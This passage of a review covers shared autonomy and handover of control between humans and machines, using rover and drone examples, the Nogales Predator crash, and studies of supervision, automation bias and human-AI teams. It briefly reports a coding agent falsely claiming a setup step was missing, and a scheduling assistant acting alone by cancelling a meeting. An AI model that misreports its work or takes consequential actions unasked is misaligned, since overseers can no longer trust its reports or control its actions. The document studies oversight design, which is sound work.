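The methods of Dragan and Srinivasa and of Javdani and colleagues need a list of possible goals. Newer systems can work without one by using a trained model that turns camera images, and sometimes a written instruction, directly into movements. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) blended such a model's commands with those of a person using a gamepad. Fourteen people took part in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm. The tasks included putting cups on plates and taking a pen out of a cup.

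The researchers compared three ways to set α while the person was giving input. Equal blending fixed α at 0.5. Takeover set it to 0, giving the person full command. The third method calculated α from the angle θ between the two commands, as 1/(1 + exp(−6 cos θ)), so the model had more control when the directions agreed.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8% | 8% |
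| Person alone | 44% | 35% |
| Equal blending | 44% | 64% |
| Agreement-based blending | 75% | 67% |
| Takeover | 66% | 77% |

In simulation, equal blending did no better than the person alone and did not reduce people's reported workload. Zhou and colleagues think the workload stayed high probably because one task required a long movement in the opposite direction to the model's. This conflict may also have limited the success rate, since equal and opposite commands cancel out, as in the standstill Trautman described. On the real arm, all three methods did better than the person alone. The most successful method was letting the person take over, which is traded control during the correction.

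Agreement-based blending would avoid the rock, but perhaps not as the driver wished. The two commands are 60 degrees apart, which is fairly good agreement under the formula whether or not there is a rock between them, so α is about 0.95. The rover would turn roughly 28 degrees right even though the driver had chosen left.

Smith and colleagues use blending to train robots. In the usual method, a robot attempts a task, a person takes full control to correct mistakes, and the robot learns from the corrections. Their method, BlenDAgger, instead blends the person's correction with the robot's own command. The robot's share falls if the two commands differ, if the scene is unlike the robot's training data, or if the person pushes the controller harder. At full push, the formula sets a target of less than 1% for the robot's share, so a driver pushing fully left at the rock would soon have almost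 complete control.

Two experienced demonstrators, both among the researchers, gave robots blended corrections on two real tasks, putting a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds into a bag. Robots trained this way later succeeded on their own at least 30 percentage points more often than robots trained in the usual way. Fourteen novices also finished the tasks faster with blended corrections, but their data led to smaller improvements.

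None of this shows that learned assistance would work on the Moon. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the delay between the controller and the real arm was about 15 milliseconds, so people could correct a movement almost as soon as it went wrong.

### Dividing the task

Designers can also divide a task into parts and assign each part to the human or the machine. Chen and colleagues tested this with a two-armed construction robot in a laboratory. They split drilling into five subtasks. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset chose the target and controlled the approach and withdrawal, while the robot aligned the drill and made the hole.

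Ten novices made 100 drilling attempts in each mode they used. They succeeded in 53% of attempts when they controlled everything and 82% when they shared the task with the robot. The robot alone succeeded in 96%, but only with good lighting and a clear view. When the researchers covered three-quarters of the target area, the robot's success rate alone fell to 33%, compared with 73% under shared control, where the novices could reinterpret the scene, correct the robot's position and try again.

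To describe such arrangements, Chen and colleagues use the subtask allocation ratio, or SAR:

SAR = subtasks controlled by the human / all subtasks

For drilling, it was 3/5, or 0.6. A continuous version averages the human's share of control, 1 − α, over each subtask and then across all subtasks.

Chen and colleagues warn that different allocations can have the same ratio. There are ten ways to give a human three of five subtasks, and all have a ratio of 0.6. In a separate experiment with this ratio, the operators chose the target, approached it and aligned the drill, and the robot drilled and withdrew. Success was 72%, compared with 82% in the first experiment, and the average error in the drill's angle was 12.2 degrees, compared with 2.2. The procedure may explain part of the difference, because only the first experiment let operators step in flexibly to recover from problems.

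A comparison within the second experiment gives clearer evidence that alignment mattered. When the robot aligned the drill and the human only chose the target and approached it, success was 88% and the angle error was 3 degrees. When the human also aligned the drill, success fell to 72% and the angle error rose to 12.2 degrees.

The ratio also depends on how finely the task is divided. Elsewhere in the same work, Chen and colleagues describe drilling as three subtasks, with the human bringing the drill near the target and the robot aligning and drilling. That gives a ratio of 0.33, although the robot does the same two subtasks as in the version that scores 0.6. The ratio does not measure how much of the outcome the human caused, because it counts every subtask equally.

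Suppose a lunar rover's four subtasks are choosing a route, setting a speed, detecting wheel slip and stopping. A driver on Earth could do the first two and leave the others to the rover, or the reverse. The rover does half the subtasks in both arrangements, a ratio of 0.5, but only the first arrangement allows it to stop before a signal could travel to Earth and back.

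## When should control pass between human and machine?

A fixed division of tasks works when the human is always better at some tasks and the machine at the others. But a rover's software may be reliable on firm soil and poor on loose soil, and its driver may be at the desk for only part of the day. In traded control, a person or a system has to judge case by case whether to hand over a decision.

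The deadline rule settles some cases, because there is no point in asking a person whose answer would arrive too late. In the other cases, asking may lead to a better decision but takes time.

### Is an answer worth the wait?

Suppose a rover has stopped at the foot of a slope. Its software can choose a route now or ask the driver on Earth. The software would succeed with probability p and the driver with probability h. The driver answers in time with probability q. Success is worth V, failure is worth nothing, and each minute of waiting subtracts c from the value of the outcome. If no answer comes, the software chooses the route itself and still succeeds with probability p.

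Acting at once is worth pV on average. Asking and waiting w minutes is worth qhV + (1 − q)pV − cw. Asking is therefore better when:

q(h − p)V > cw

With p = 0.90, h = 0.97, q = 0.8 and V = 100, the left side is 0.8 × 0.07 × 100 = 5.6. If each minute of waiting loses 2 units of value, asking is worthwhile for waits of up to 2.8 minutes.

On the Moon, a typical signal round trip of 5 to 14 seconds leaves the driver more than two and a half minutes to study the pictures and decide. On Mars, the round trip alone takes 6 to 44 minutes, so with these numbers the rover should never ask the driver. For a 20-minute round trip, asking would be worthwhile only if the penalty for waiting were less than 0.28 a minute or the value of success were more than about 714. The first condition might hold for a rover parked on firm ground with a full battery, and the second for a decision that could destroy the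 rover.

The result depends heavily on how accurately the software estimates its own chance of success. If it overestimates that chance as 0.96, the break-even wait falls from 2.8 minutes to 24 seconds, so overconfident software will ask the driver for help too rarely. The driver's 0.97 must also be the chance of success for this driver working from these pictures, which may be much lower than an expert's would be on the spot.

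The assumption about silence matters too. If the light is fading and the software's chance of success falls to 0.80 by the time it stops waiting for a reply, the break-even wait drops to 1.8 minutes. If it falls to 0.62, asking is never better than acting at once. If the rover had no fallback, so that silence meant failure, asking would be worth at most 0.8 × 97 = 77.6, compared with 90 for acting at once, and even a better driver on Earth couldn't close that gap.

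### When to stop waiting

The inequality treats the wait as a single block, but a rover can reconsider every minute. If the driver has a probability r of answering in the next minute, waiting that minute is worthwhile when r(h − p)V > c. The formula doesn't include the time already spent waiting, so if these values stay the same, a rover that was right to ask should keep waiting however long the silence lasts. A time limit makes sense only if something changes. The loss from waiting another minute may grow, the software's chance of success may fall, or the longer silence may make it less likely that anyone is there.

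A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard way to plan for such changes. The designer lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and the reward or penalty for reaching it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include any relevant history. A computer then finds the best policy, which gives the best action for every state, often by working backwards from the end.

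For example, suppose the driver has a 50% chance of answering in any minute, and an answer is worth 7 more than the software's own decision. As the battery drains, waiting loses 1 in the first minute, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on. The table shows how much better it is to wait than to act immediately, including the value of any later waiting.

| Minutes already waited | Cost of the next minute | Advantage of waiting | Best action |
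|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.375 | Wait |
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 | Wait |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 3 | 4 | −0.5 | Act |

The rover should ask the operator for a route, wait three minutes, then choose the route itself if no answer has come. Waiting is harder to justify on Mars, because a signal must travel to Earth and back before the rover can receive an answer.

### Lessons from office assistants

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, call a plan for passing control between human and machine a transfer-of-control strategy. They write "ask the human, wait five minutes, then let the software decide" as H(5)A. A strategy can also include an action that allows more time for the decision, which they label D. A rover, for example, could back away to firm ground.

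Researchers at the University of Southern California developed the idea after a failure. Their group used software assistants, each called Friday, to reschedule meetings, order lunch and find speakers. In an early version, Friday learned from examples when to ask its user, then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting by five minutes almost 50 times.

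The limit failed because it didn't account for how much harm a wrong decision would do or how likely the user was to answer. The researchers' model includes both, along with the drawbacks of keeping colleagues waiting and of a postponement. The table gives the model's estimates of the average value of four strategies.

| Situation | Friday decides | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then Friday decides | Ask, postpone, then Friday decides |
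|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses come from the assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so they are weak evidence about real meetings. The other columns are more informative. Asking first was worth much more than acting alone for a small meeting, but gained nothing for a large one when the user was away. Postponing helped very slightly in one case and did harm in the other two.

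The working system used an MDP with 2,800 states for each meeting. Ten people used it between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday made at least half of the postponements without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that it never repeated the serious mistakes of the earlier version. Their evidence is a before-and-after comparison in one office. The model also assumed that users' answers were always right, but a driver judging a distant slope could easily be wrong.

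Simple strategies were sometimes enough. For choosing a speaker, where the costs and response patterns hardly varied, the researchers replaced the MDP with three lines of code that requested input and later took over, with nearly the same timing. But in 70% of tests on randomly generated teams, the best strategy transferred control more than once.

As the penalty for postponing rose, Friday's policy asked for help more often at first, then less often. When the penalty was low, mistakes mattered little, so Friday could act alone. When it was very high, Friday could confidently rule out postponing. It needed its user most at penalties in between, where the right choice was least clear.

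Users could overrule the calculation in advance by forbidding particular actions or states. One rule barred Friday from acting alone five minutes before a meeting if colleagues had already received information about the user's attendance. The planner also avoided earlier actions that could lead to a violation. Pre-authorised limits on a rover could work the same way. If the rover may not cross a slope after dark, the planner should also reject a route that would leave it halfway across at sunset.

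### Planning around a person's attention

Friday's MDP included the user's location because people answered faster at their desks. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, AAMAS 2026) generalises this. Its planner's state includes the task and an "interaction context", which covers who has the initiative and how responsive the human is. The planner can then account for how asking now will affect the person's engagement later.

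*From Proposal to Execution* (2026), by the same researchers, describes the mechanism in more detail. The software proposes an action, someone evaluates it, and the result determines what the machine does. The context consists of a level of autonomy and a level of attention. If a rover proposes crossing a slope while its driver is attentive, the driver accepts or rejects the route. If the driver's attention is low, the same proposal might go unread and trigger a fallback, such as staying put. Because the planner can predict this, it might ask before the driver's shift ends or save its questions for the most important decisions.

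Shekhar and colleagues prove that their model reduces to an ordinary MDP, so existing methods can solve it. The framework covers one human and one machine, and it assumes that the planner can observe the context. That assumption is hard to meet for a distant rover, because even if software on Earth could measure a driver's attention perfectly, the measurement would be at least 3 minutes old when it reached Mars.

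Attention also affects whether a person should step in without being asked. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, include the effort and risk of switching, and the probability that a person who ought to override the machine will actually do so. When only the human tries to switch, a takeover pays if:

saving from human control > switching cost / probability of overriding

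If switching carries a penalty of 2 and an alert driver overrides with probability 0.8, human control has to save more than 2.5 to justify the attempt. If the driver is tired and the probability is 0.2, it has to save more than 10. The machine can also request the takeover. If the request adds a penalty of 1, the total switching penalty is 3, but in the model, a requested takeover always happens. A request therefore helps most when the driver is inattentive, although real drivers may miss requests too.

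Switching costs also affect when to hand control back. With the same numbers, the human should return control only if the machine would save more than 3. This prevents small changes in the situation from sending control back and forth. Banik and Hovakimyan found that their method cost less than permanent human or machine control when regulating a small drone's altitude. They leave measuring the override probability in real operators to future work.

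Researchers have begun to apply similar models to software agents that write code. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes an agent that looked for a file in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found it, and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. A supervisor who sees the first error could take over, check later work more closely or let the agent continue. In the model, how much to check is a separate choice from who is in control. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that transfer-of-control rules could determine when such agents act, ask for information, seek authorisation or return control.

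### A map of waiting times for drones

The drone system that Tabassum and Bai tested is a handover rule of this kind, with safe waiting times calculated before the flight. Its Markov decision process has two actions: waiting for the pilot or letting the onboard system evade. Evading scores zero. Waiting scores one point per second, minus a penalty that grows as the other aircraft gets closer. The score for waiting stays positive unless the predicted horizontal distance is under 1,220 metres and the vertical distance is under 122 metres.

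The calculated waiting times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds, and most were between 5 and 10. They were shorter when the aircraft approached head-on than when one was overtaking the other. During a flight, the drone waited only if the map gave a waiting time of at least 4 seconds and its software predicted no dangerous approach in the near future.

When the delay varied, the drone passed control to its onboard system 87,153 times because no command had arrived. The new method reduced that to 10,278. It also reduced the number of arriving commands that the onboard system overrode from 7,564 to zero. The map may explain only part of this improvement, because a simpler version that always waited 5 seconds received slightly more commands than the version with the map when the delay was a constant 5 seconds. The map should be more useful when nobody knows the delay in advance.

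The effect on safety was less clear. With the map and a varying delay, fewer encounters involved a loss of safe separation, but the estimated risk of such a loss per flight hour rose by about 19%. The estimate counts moments rather than encounters, so the drones may have come too close less often but stayed too close for longer. Both risk estimates fell within the official "remote" category, and the violations were brief. The pilots were simulated, so the study shows how the rule performs when commands arrive late, but not how well people would use the extra time.

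Under the handover inequality, waiting is worthwhile only if the human is likely to do better than the machine. In this system, the drone earns points for waiting whether or not the pilot's decision would be better, because Tabassum and Bai wanted to increase the pilot's involvement. That may be a reasonable aim, but designers should say so, so that nobody mistakes more human involvement for more safety.

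### How long does a takeover take?

All these rules need an estimate of how quickly people respond. Scerri and colleagues estimated average response times for their office system and assumed that a user who had not yet answered was equally likely to do so in any given minute. Under that assumption, the chance of an answer within t minutes is 1 − exp(−t/average), so a fixed five-minute limit could be far too short or too long, depending on the average.

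| Request | Estimated average response | Chance of an answer within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Message on the user's office computer | 5 minutes | 63% |
| Message on a handheld computer | 1 hour | 8% |
| Asking whether the user will give a talk | 2 days | 0.2% |

The same person can decide promptly or too slowly, depending on where the request appears and how hard the question is. People who have watched a reliable machine for hours may also lose vigilance and respond more slowly.

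These figures are for office decisions. The operator of a moving machine has to respond much faster, and must also find out what the machine is doing, which can take minutes even though reaching the controls may take a second. In the 2006 crash of a US border patrol drone, the pilot took control almost at once but did not work out what was wrong in time.

### The crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a pilot on the ground was flying an uncrewed Predator B aircraft along the border between Arizona and Mexico. The control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot used one to fly the aircraft, and a Border Patrol agent used the other to operate its camera.

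Each console had a lever with two functions. On the pilot's console, the forward position kept fuel flowing to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and was usually in the middle position. If the camera console took over the flying, its lever became a fuel control.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot's console froze and the pilot decided to switch to the other one. The checklist called for pilots in both seats and matching controls, but the pilot was in a hurry, did not use it and left the lever in the middle.

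| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the camera console. |
| 03:32:58 | The lever is in the stop position. |
| 03:33:01 | A lower screen displays an engine-failure warning. |
| 03:33:15 | The station loses the camera picture. |
| 03:35:03 | The station loses all data and video from the aircraft. |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground. |

The engine-failure warning appeared within four seconds of the switch, but several things made it easy to miss. The alarm used the same tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had failed. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) adds that the main screen on the camera console was not showing engine data, and that the lower screen mixed the warning with others without ranking them by urgency. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and thought the second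 console had frozen too. That console was working, and a quick diagnosis should have allowed the pilot to restart the engine.

Instead, the pilot and technician shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would follow its automatic route for a lost link. This second handover, from human to machine, also failed. The software could steer the aircraft along the route but could not reopen the fuel valve. The automatic restart system needed the satellite link, which the aircraft had switched off to save power while running on batteries. The aircraft descended below the line of sight of the station's antenna and crashed within about 90 metres of a house, but no one was hurt.

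An instructor arrived at the station from another building after the technician had turned off the transmitter. The instructor noticed that the controls were in the wrong positions, but by then it was too late to restore contact. The pilot had flown the older Predator A for 519 hours, but that model had no such lever. The pilot had 27 hours of experience on the Predator B and no recorded training in switching consoles.

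The NTSB cited the pilot's failure to use the checklist as part of the probable cause, but it also criticised the design. In 2004, the engine of a similar Coast Guard aircraft had stopped in the same way, but the crew restarted it. A proposal made after the Nogales crash would have the consoles block a transfer when their levers were in different positions, which would protect even a pilot in a hurry.

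### Steps in a safe handover

The crash and the planning models together suggest a procedure with six steps:

1. Request: The side giving up control specifies the decision it needs and the deadline. A distinctive alarm helps people recognise an urgent request.
2. Situation summary: The receiver gets the machine's position, speed, faults and current plan, with the most urgent information first.
3. Matching: The new controls take on the settings already in use. If they differ, the system blocks the transfer.
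4. Acceptance: The receiver explicitly takes control. Until then, the side that made the request remains in command.
5. Time limit: The request expires if nobody accepts it in time.
6. Safe state: If the request expires, the machine goes to a condition it can hold while it waits for help.

On a rover, matching could prevent a sudden jump in speed when a driver takes over with the joystick in the wrong position. Acceptance prevents a period in which the driver believes the software is steering while the software is waiting for the driver's commands. When the machine is taking over, acceptance should also depend on whether it can do the job. The Predator's software took over an aircraft without engine power and had no means of restoring power.

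A safe state needs as much planning as the handover itself. The Predator's lost-link route was a loop that the aircraft would fly until someone restored contact or it ran out of fuel and crashed along the route. The NTSB found that the planners had no standard safety-based method for choosing these routes and had not done enough to avoid populated areas. It recommended giving the aircraft a way to reach a safe zone if the link did not return.

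Because of signal delay, an acceptance can arrive after the request has expired. Suppose a signal takes 10 minutes to travel each way between Earth and Mars. A rover asks for help at 12:00 with a 30-minute limit, and the request arrives at 12:10. The driver studies the slope for 15 minutes and accepts at 12:25, but the reply reaches the rover at 12:35, five minutes after the limit. By then, the rover has backed away to firm ground, and a steering command meant for its old position could send it into a rock. Each acceptance should carry an expiry time and identify the situation it applies to, so that the rover can reject an outdated one and send a new request.

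## Does a human supervisor make the outcome better?

A driver on Earth who can veto a rover's decisions will catch some of the software's mistakes but will also block some correct decisions. If the software is usually right, the driver will have far more chances to block a correct decision than to catch a mistake, so the veto may not make the rover safer.

### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose a rover's software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. A supervisor reviews them all, catches 30% of the errors and blocks 1% of the correct decisions.

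| | No supervisor | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions carried out | 200 | 140 |
| Correct decisions blocked | 0 | 98 |
| Total errors | 200 | 238 |

The error rate rises from 2% to 2.38%, even though the supervisor lets 99% of correct decisions through. In general, let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that the supervisor catches, and f the share of correct decisions that the supervisor blocks. Supervision reduces the number of errors when ec > (1 − e)f, which is the same as:

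c/f > (1 − e)/e

With an error rate of 2%, the right side is 49, so the supervisor has to be more than 49 times as likely to block a wrong decision as a correct one. This supervisor is only 30 times as likely. If the software's error rate falls to 0.2%, the requirement rises to 499. A supervisor who catches 60% of errors and blocks 1% of correct decisions has a ratio of 60, so the same supervisor would improve outcomes with the first version of the software and worsen them with the second.

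So far the two kinds of error have counted equally. If carrying out a wrong decision costs M and blocking a correct one costs B, supervision pays when:

ecM > (1 − e)fB

With the original numbers, M has to be more than about 1.63 times B for the supervisor to help. A rover on a slope easily meets this condition, since a slide could end the mission and a needless stop might waste an hour. If M is 100 and B is 1, the supervisor reduces the total loss from 20,000 to 14,098, even though the number of errors goes up. The reduction is about 0.59 per decision, so the supervisor is worth having if each review adds less than that. But if the decision is whether to fire a landing engine, the same supervisor makes the outcome worse, because a wrong veto could destroy the spacecraft just as a wrong firing could, which makes B as large as M.

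The losses also determine when to veto a single decision. Blocking it is better if the probability that it is wrong exceeds B/(B + M).

### A doubtful alert in a dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied a real case at an Israeli cheese factory. Sensors on 30 milk containers alert the control room when a container is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk. Flushing it wastes 5,040 shekels on average. An operator who doubts an alert can climb a ladder and look inside, but if the container is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

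By the formula above, looking is worthwhile if the chance of a false alert is more than 750/5,790, or about 13%. The operators thought they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. But 99.975% of alerts are true, so even when the operator believes that the container is full, the chance that the alert is false is only about 0.2%. Douer and colleagues conclude that the operator should always comply with the alert.

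By the factory's figures, an operator who checked every doubtful alert would make about 389 needless trips a month. The trips would cost roughly 292,000 shekels and save about 4,500. The operator's memory would have to be right about 99.8% of the time for the trips to pay for themselves.

This is an average over all alerts, but some doubts are better founded than others. In one scenario the researchers presented to the factory's staff, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour before the alert, and a full container lasts about four hours. A supervisor who remembered filling it would have had much stronger reason to doubt the alert than the 90% figure implies. An operator could reasonably comply with nearly every alert and still check the few that conflict with something they know.

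### The tasks that automation leaves behind

The arithmetic treats the supervisor's catch rate as fixed, but Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that automation lowers it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the difficult ones. They also ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice. Experienced plant operators make a few well-timed adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly, and an expert who has only watched for months may have become inexperienced. Operators also learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Supervisors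 also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than ordinary operation.

Operators need an up-to-date picture of the process too. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. A supervisor who has to act at once can't do this.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

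Engineers often install a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, then ask a person to check those decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how it could be adequate for reviewing them.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and it mostly concerns factories and cockpits. Much of it also applies to rovers. For example, a driver who has approved 500 good routes in a row may not have steered by hand for months. But the difficulties Bainbridge describes are worst under time pressure, which is lower when a rover can stop safely.

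### Complacency, bias and lost awareness

Researchers use the term complacency for checking a machine too little because it usually works. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, it occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. It can lead a driver to make errors of omission, such as overlooking loose soil because the software gave no warning, and errors of commission, such as following a recommended route into rocks that are visible in the pictures.

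A supervisor who loses situation awareness no longer knows what the machine is doing, what that means, or what is likely to happen next. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific with a gradually failing engine. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the pilot did not notice the failure. When the autopilot stopped compensating, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

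### What happens when the automation fails

Kaber and Endsley had 30 students play a simulation in which they had to eliminate moving coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. The researchers tested ten ways of dividing the work between player and computer. In some trials the automation failed three times without warning, and the student had to do everything by hand for a minute.

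The students let the most boxes through when they had no automation. They dealt with the most boxes when they planned the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped with the planning, possibly because planning jointly was extra work.

A later experiment used a task closer to space operations. In *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, Li, Wickens and colleagues had 36 people move a simulated robot arm with software that recommended camera views and helped control the arm's path. When the software worked, people performed better and had a lower workload the more of the decision it took over. When it failed, performance fell severely among those with the most automation. The researchers recommend a medium amount of automation.

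Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. ("DOA" is the degree of automation.) Their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that, overall, people with more automation did better in routine work but worse after a failure, and had less situation awareness. The losses were largest where software went from analysing information to choosing the action. Most participants were students, though, and several of the experiments found no loss.

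Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect in licensed nuclear power crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator with different amounts of automation. With more automation, the crews had better situation awareness and did no worse when a failure occurred.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the software that guided the crews kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a rover's software reporting that a stuck wheel is fine. Wickens and colleagues also object that each condition had only eight crews, and that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. The crews did rate themselves as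 further out of the loop with more automation.

The objection about the valve seems right, so the nuclear study doesn't refute the lumberjack effect. But it shows that good automation can help trained people handle a fault elsewhere in the system. We don't yet know whether trained people cope better than students when the automation itself is wrong, which is the question most relevant to a rover's driver.

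### Human and AI together

Few of those experiments tested whether the machine would have done better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, yielded 370 comparisons. In over 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

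The measure is Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, so that studies with different scoring systems are comparable.

| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

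AI usually improved people's performance, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows show much of the reason. Adding a person helped when the person was better at the task than the AI and did harm when the AI was better.

One research team ran several tasks with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The people must have overturned more of the AI's correct answers than its wrong ones, like the supervisor in the veto example. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

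The results varied widely between experiments, and the collection leaves out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone. The AI systems are also much weaker than today's. If the pattern holds, human review will reduce accuracy on more tasks as AI improves, unless people review only the cases where they can improve the result.

### Supervising AI agents

More recently, researchers have studied people who hand a whole job to an AI agent and check the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent wrote correct code, code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or code with a silent defect that passed them.

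People readily noticed faults that made checks fail but often missed silent faults, which did not, even when they were highly confident in their review. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A supervisor's catch rate therefore depends on the kind of error as well as on the supervisor. The findings also suggest that people may help least with silent faults, where they are most needed because automatic tests can already flag the others.

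The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One checked the system's work at first, then stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. A third said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user's answers were mostly "yes" or "this did not work, fix this". Frequent approvals are therefore not proof that anyone reviewed the work.

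*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites more favourable research, in which collaboration between people and agents improved results for both real and simulated users, although communication problems added steps to tasks with simulated users. People can tell an agent about preferences and circumstances it could not otherwise learn.

### When a supervisor helps

In the favourable cases, the person had information, or a way of interpreting it, that the machine lacked. The shift supervisor at the dairy knew when someone had last filled the container. In Chen and colleagues' drilling experiment, the novices could make sense of a partly covered target that the robot could not handle alone.

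Showing a rover's driver the original camera pictures, or soil measurements from an earlier mission, alongside the software's map would make some of the map's errors visible. This could help the driver catch more errors without becoming more suspicious in general. More general suspicion would mostly lead the driver to add needless blocks.

How much time the supervisor has also matters. Bainbridge criticizes monitoring but concludes that people "working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers". A driver with an hour to study a slope is in a much better position than one with ten seconds to veto a route.

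### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to leave the final choice of action with a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets for pilots. When the pilots controlled the weapon's release, they responded faster to a monitoring task than they did under full automation. This shows that they stayed more alert, but not that they made better decisions about the weapon. Li and colleagues' results suggest that leaving the final choice with a person somewhat reduces routine performance.

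Bainbridge recommends that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, where that is impractical, train in a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but teaching fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic, expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies as well as known failures. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice at work.

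Designers can also make failures easier to see. Bainbridge argues that automatic systems should "fail obviously", and Dissanayake and colleagues' results support this. For example, a rover whose software steers against a dragging wheel should report how hard it is compensating, so that the driver knows about the problem before the steering reaches its limit. Too many warnings would undo the benefit. Staging fake failures to keep operators alert is also risky, because they may stop trusting the system.

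Some popular remedies have helped less than hoped. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose that military AI systems require human approval once a situation passes a set level of escalation, and that the systems keep auditable decision logs. The paper gives no test results. The veto arithmetic suggests that such checkpoints would work best where a wrong action does far more harm than a delay and the person deciding has independent information, and that elsewhere the checkpoints could add errors.

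Another option is to give people only the parts of a task that they do better than the machine. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues found divided the task this way in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

### One operator, several machines

Every remedy takes some of the operator's time, and an operator with several machines has less time for each machine. At the dairy, the 30 containers produce about 144 alerts a day. Inspecting a container takes 15 minutes, so checking every alert would take 36 hours a day.

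For rovers, suppose each one drives for 27 minutes on average before it needs help, and the driver then spends 3 minutes on it. One driver could serve at most (27 + 3)/3 = 10 rovers, and only if no two ever needed help at once. If the requests come at random and vary in length, a standard queueing model gives these averages:

| Rovers | Driver's time spent helping | Wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
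| 2 | 20% | 18 seconds |
| 5 | 48% | 1.6 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 6.1 minutes |

The signal delay adds to these waits. With ten rovers, the driver also has little time to watch for problems that no rover has reported, and complacency develops under these conditions. If the driver needs another 2 minutes to understand each rover's situation before helping, the maximum falls from ten rovers to six.

Software can take over some of the work when the driver is busy, but Bainbridge warns that people must know which tasks the computer is handling, or the same confusion arises as in a human team with unclear duties. They may also reject the help. In one study Bainbridge cites, operators let the computer assign most of the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy.

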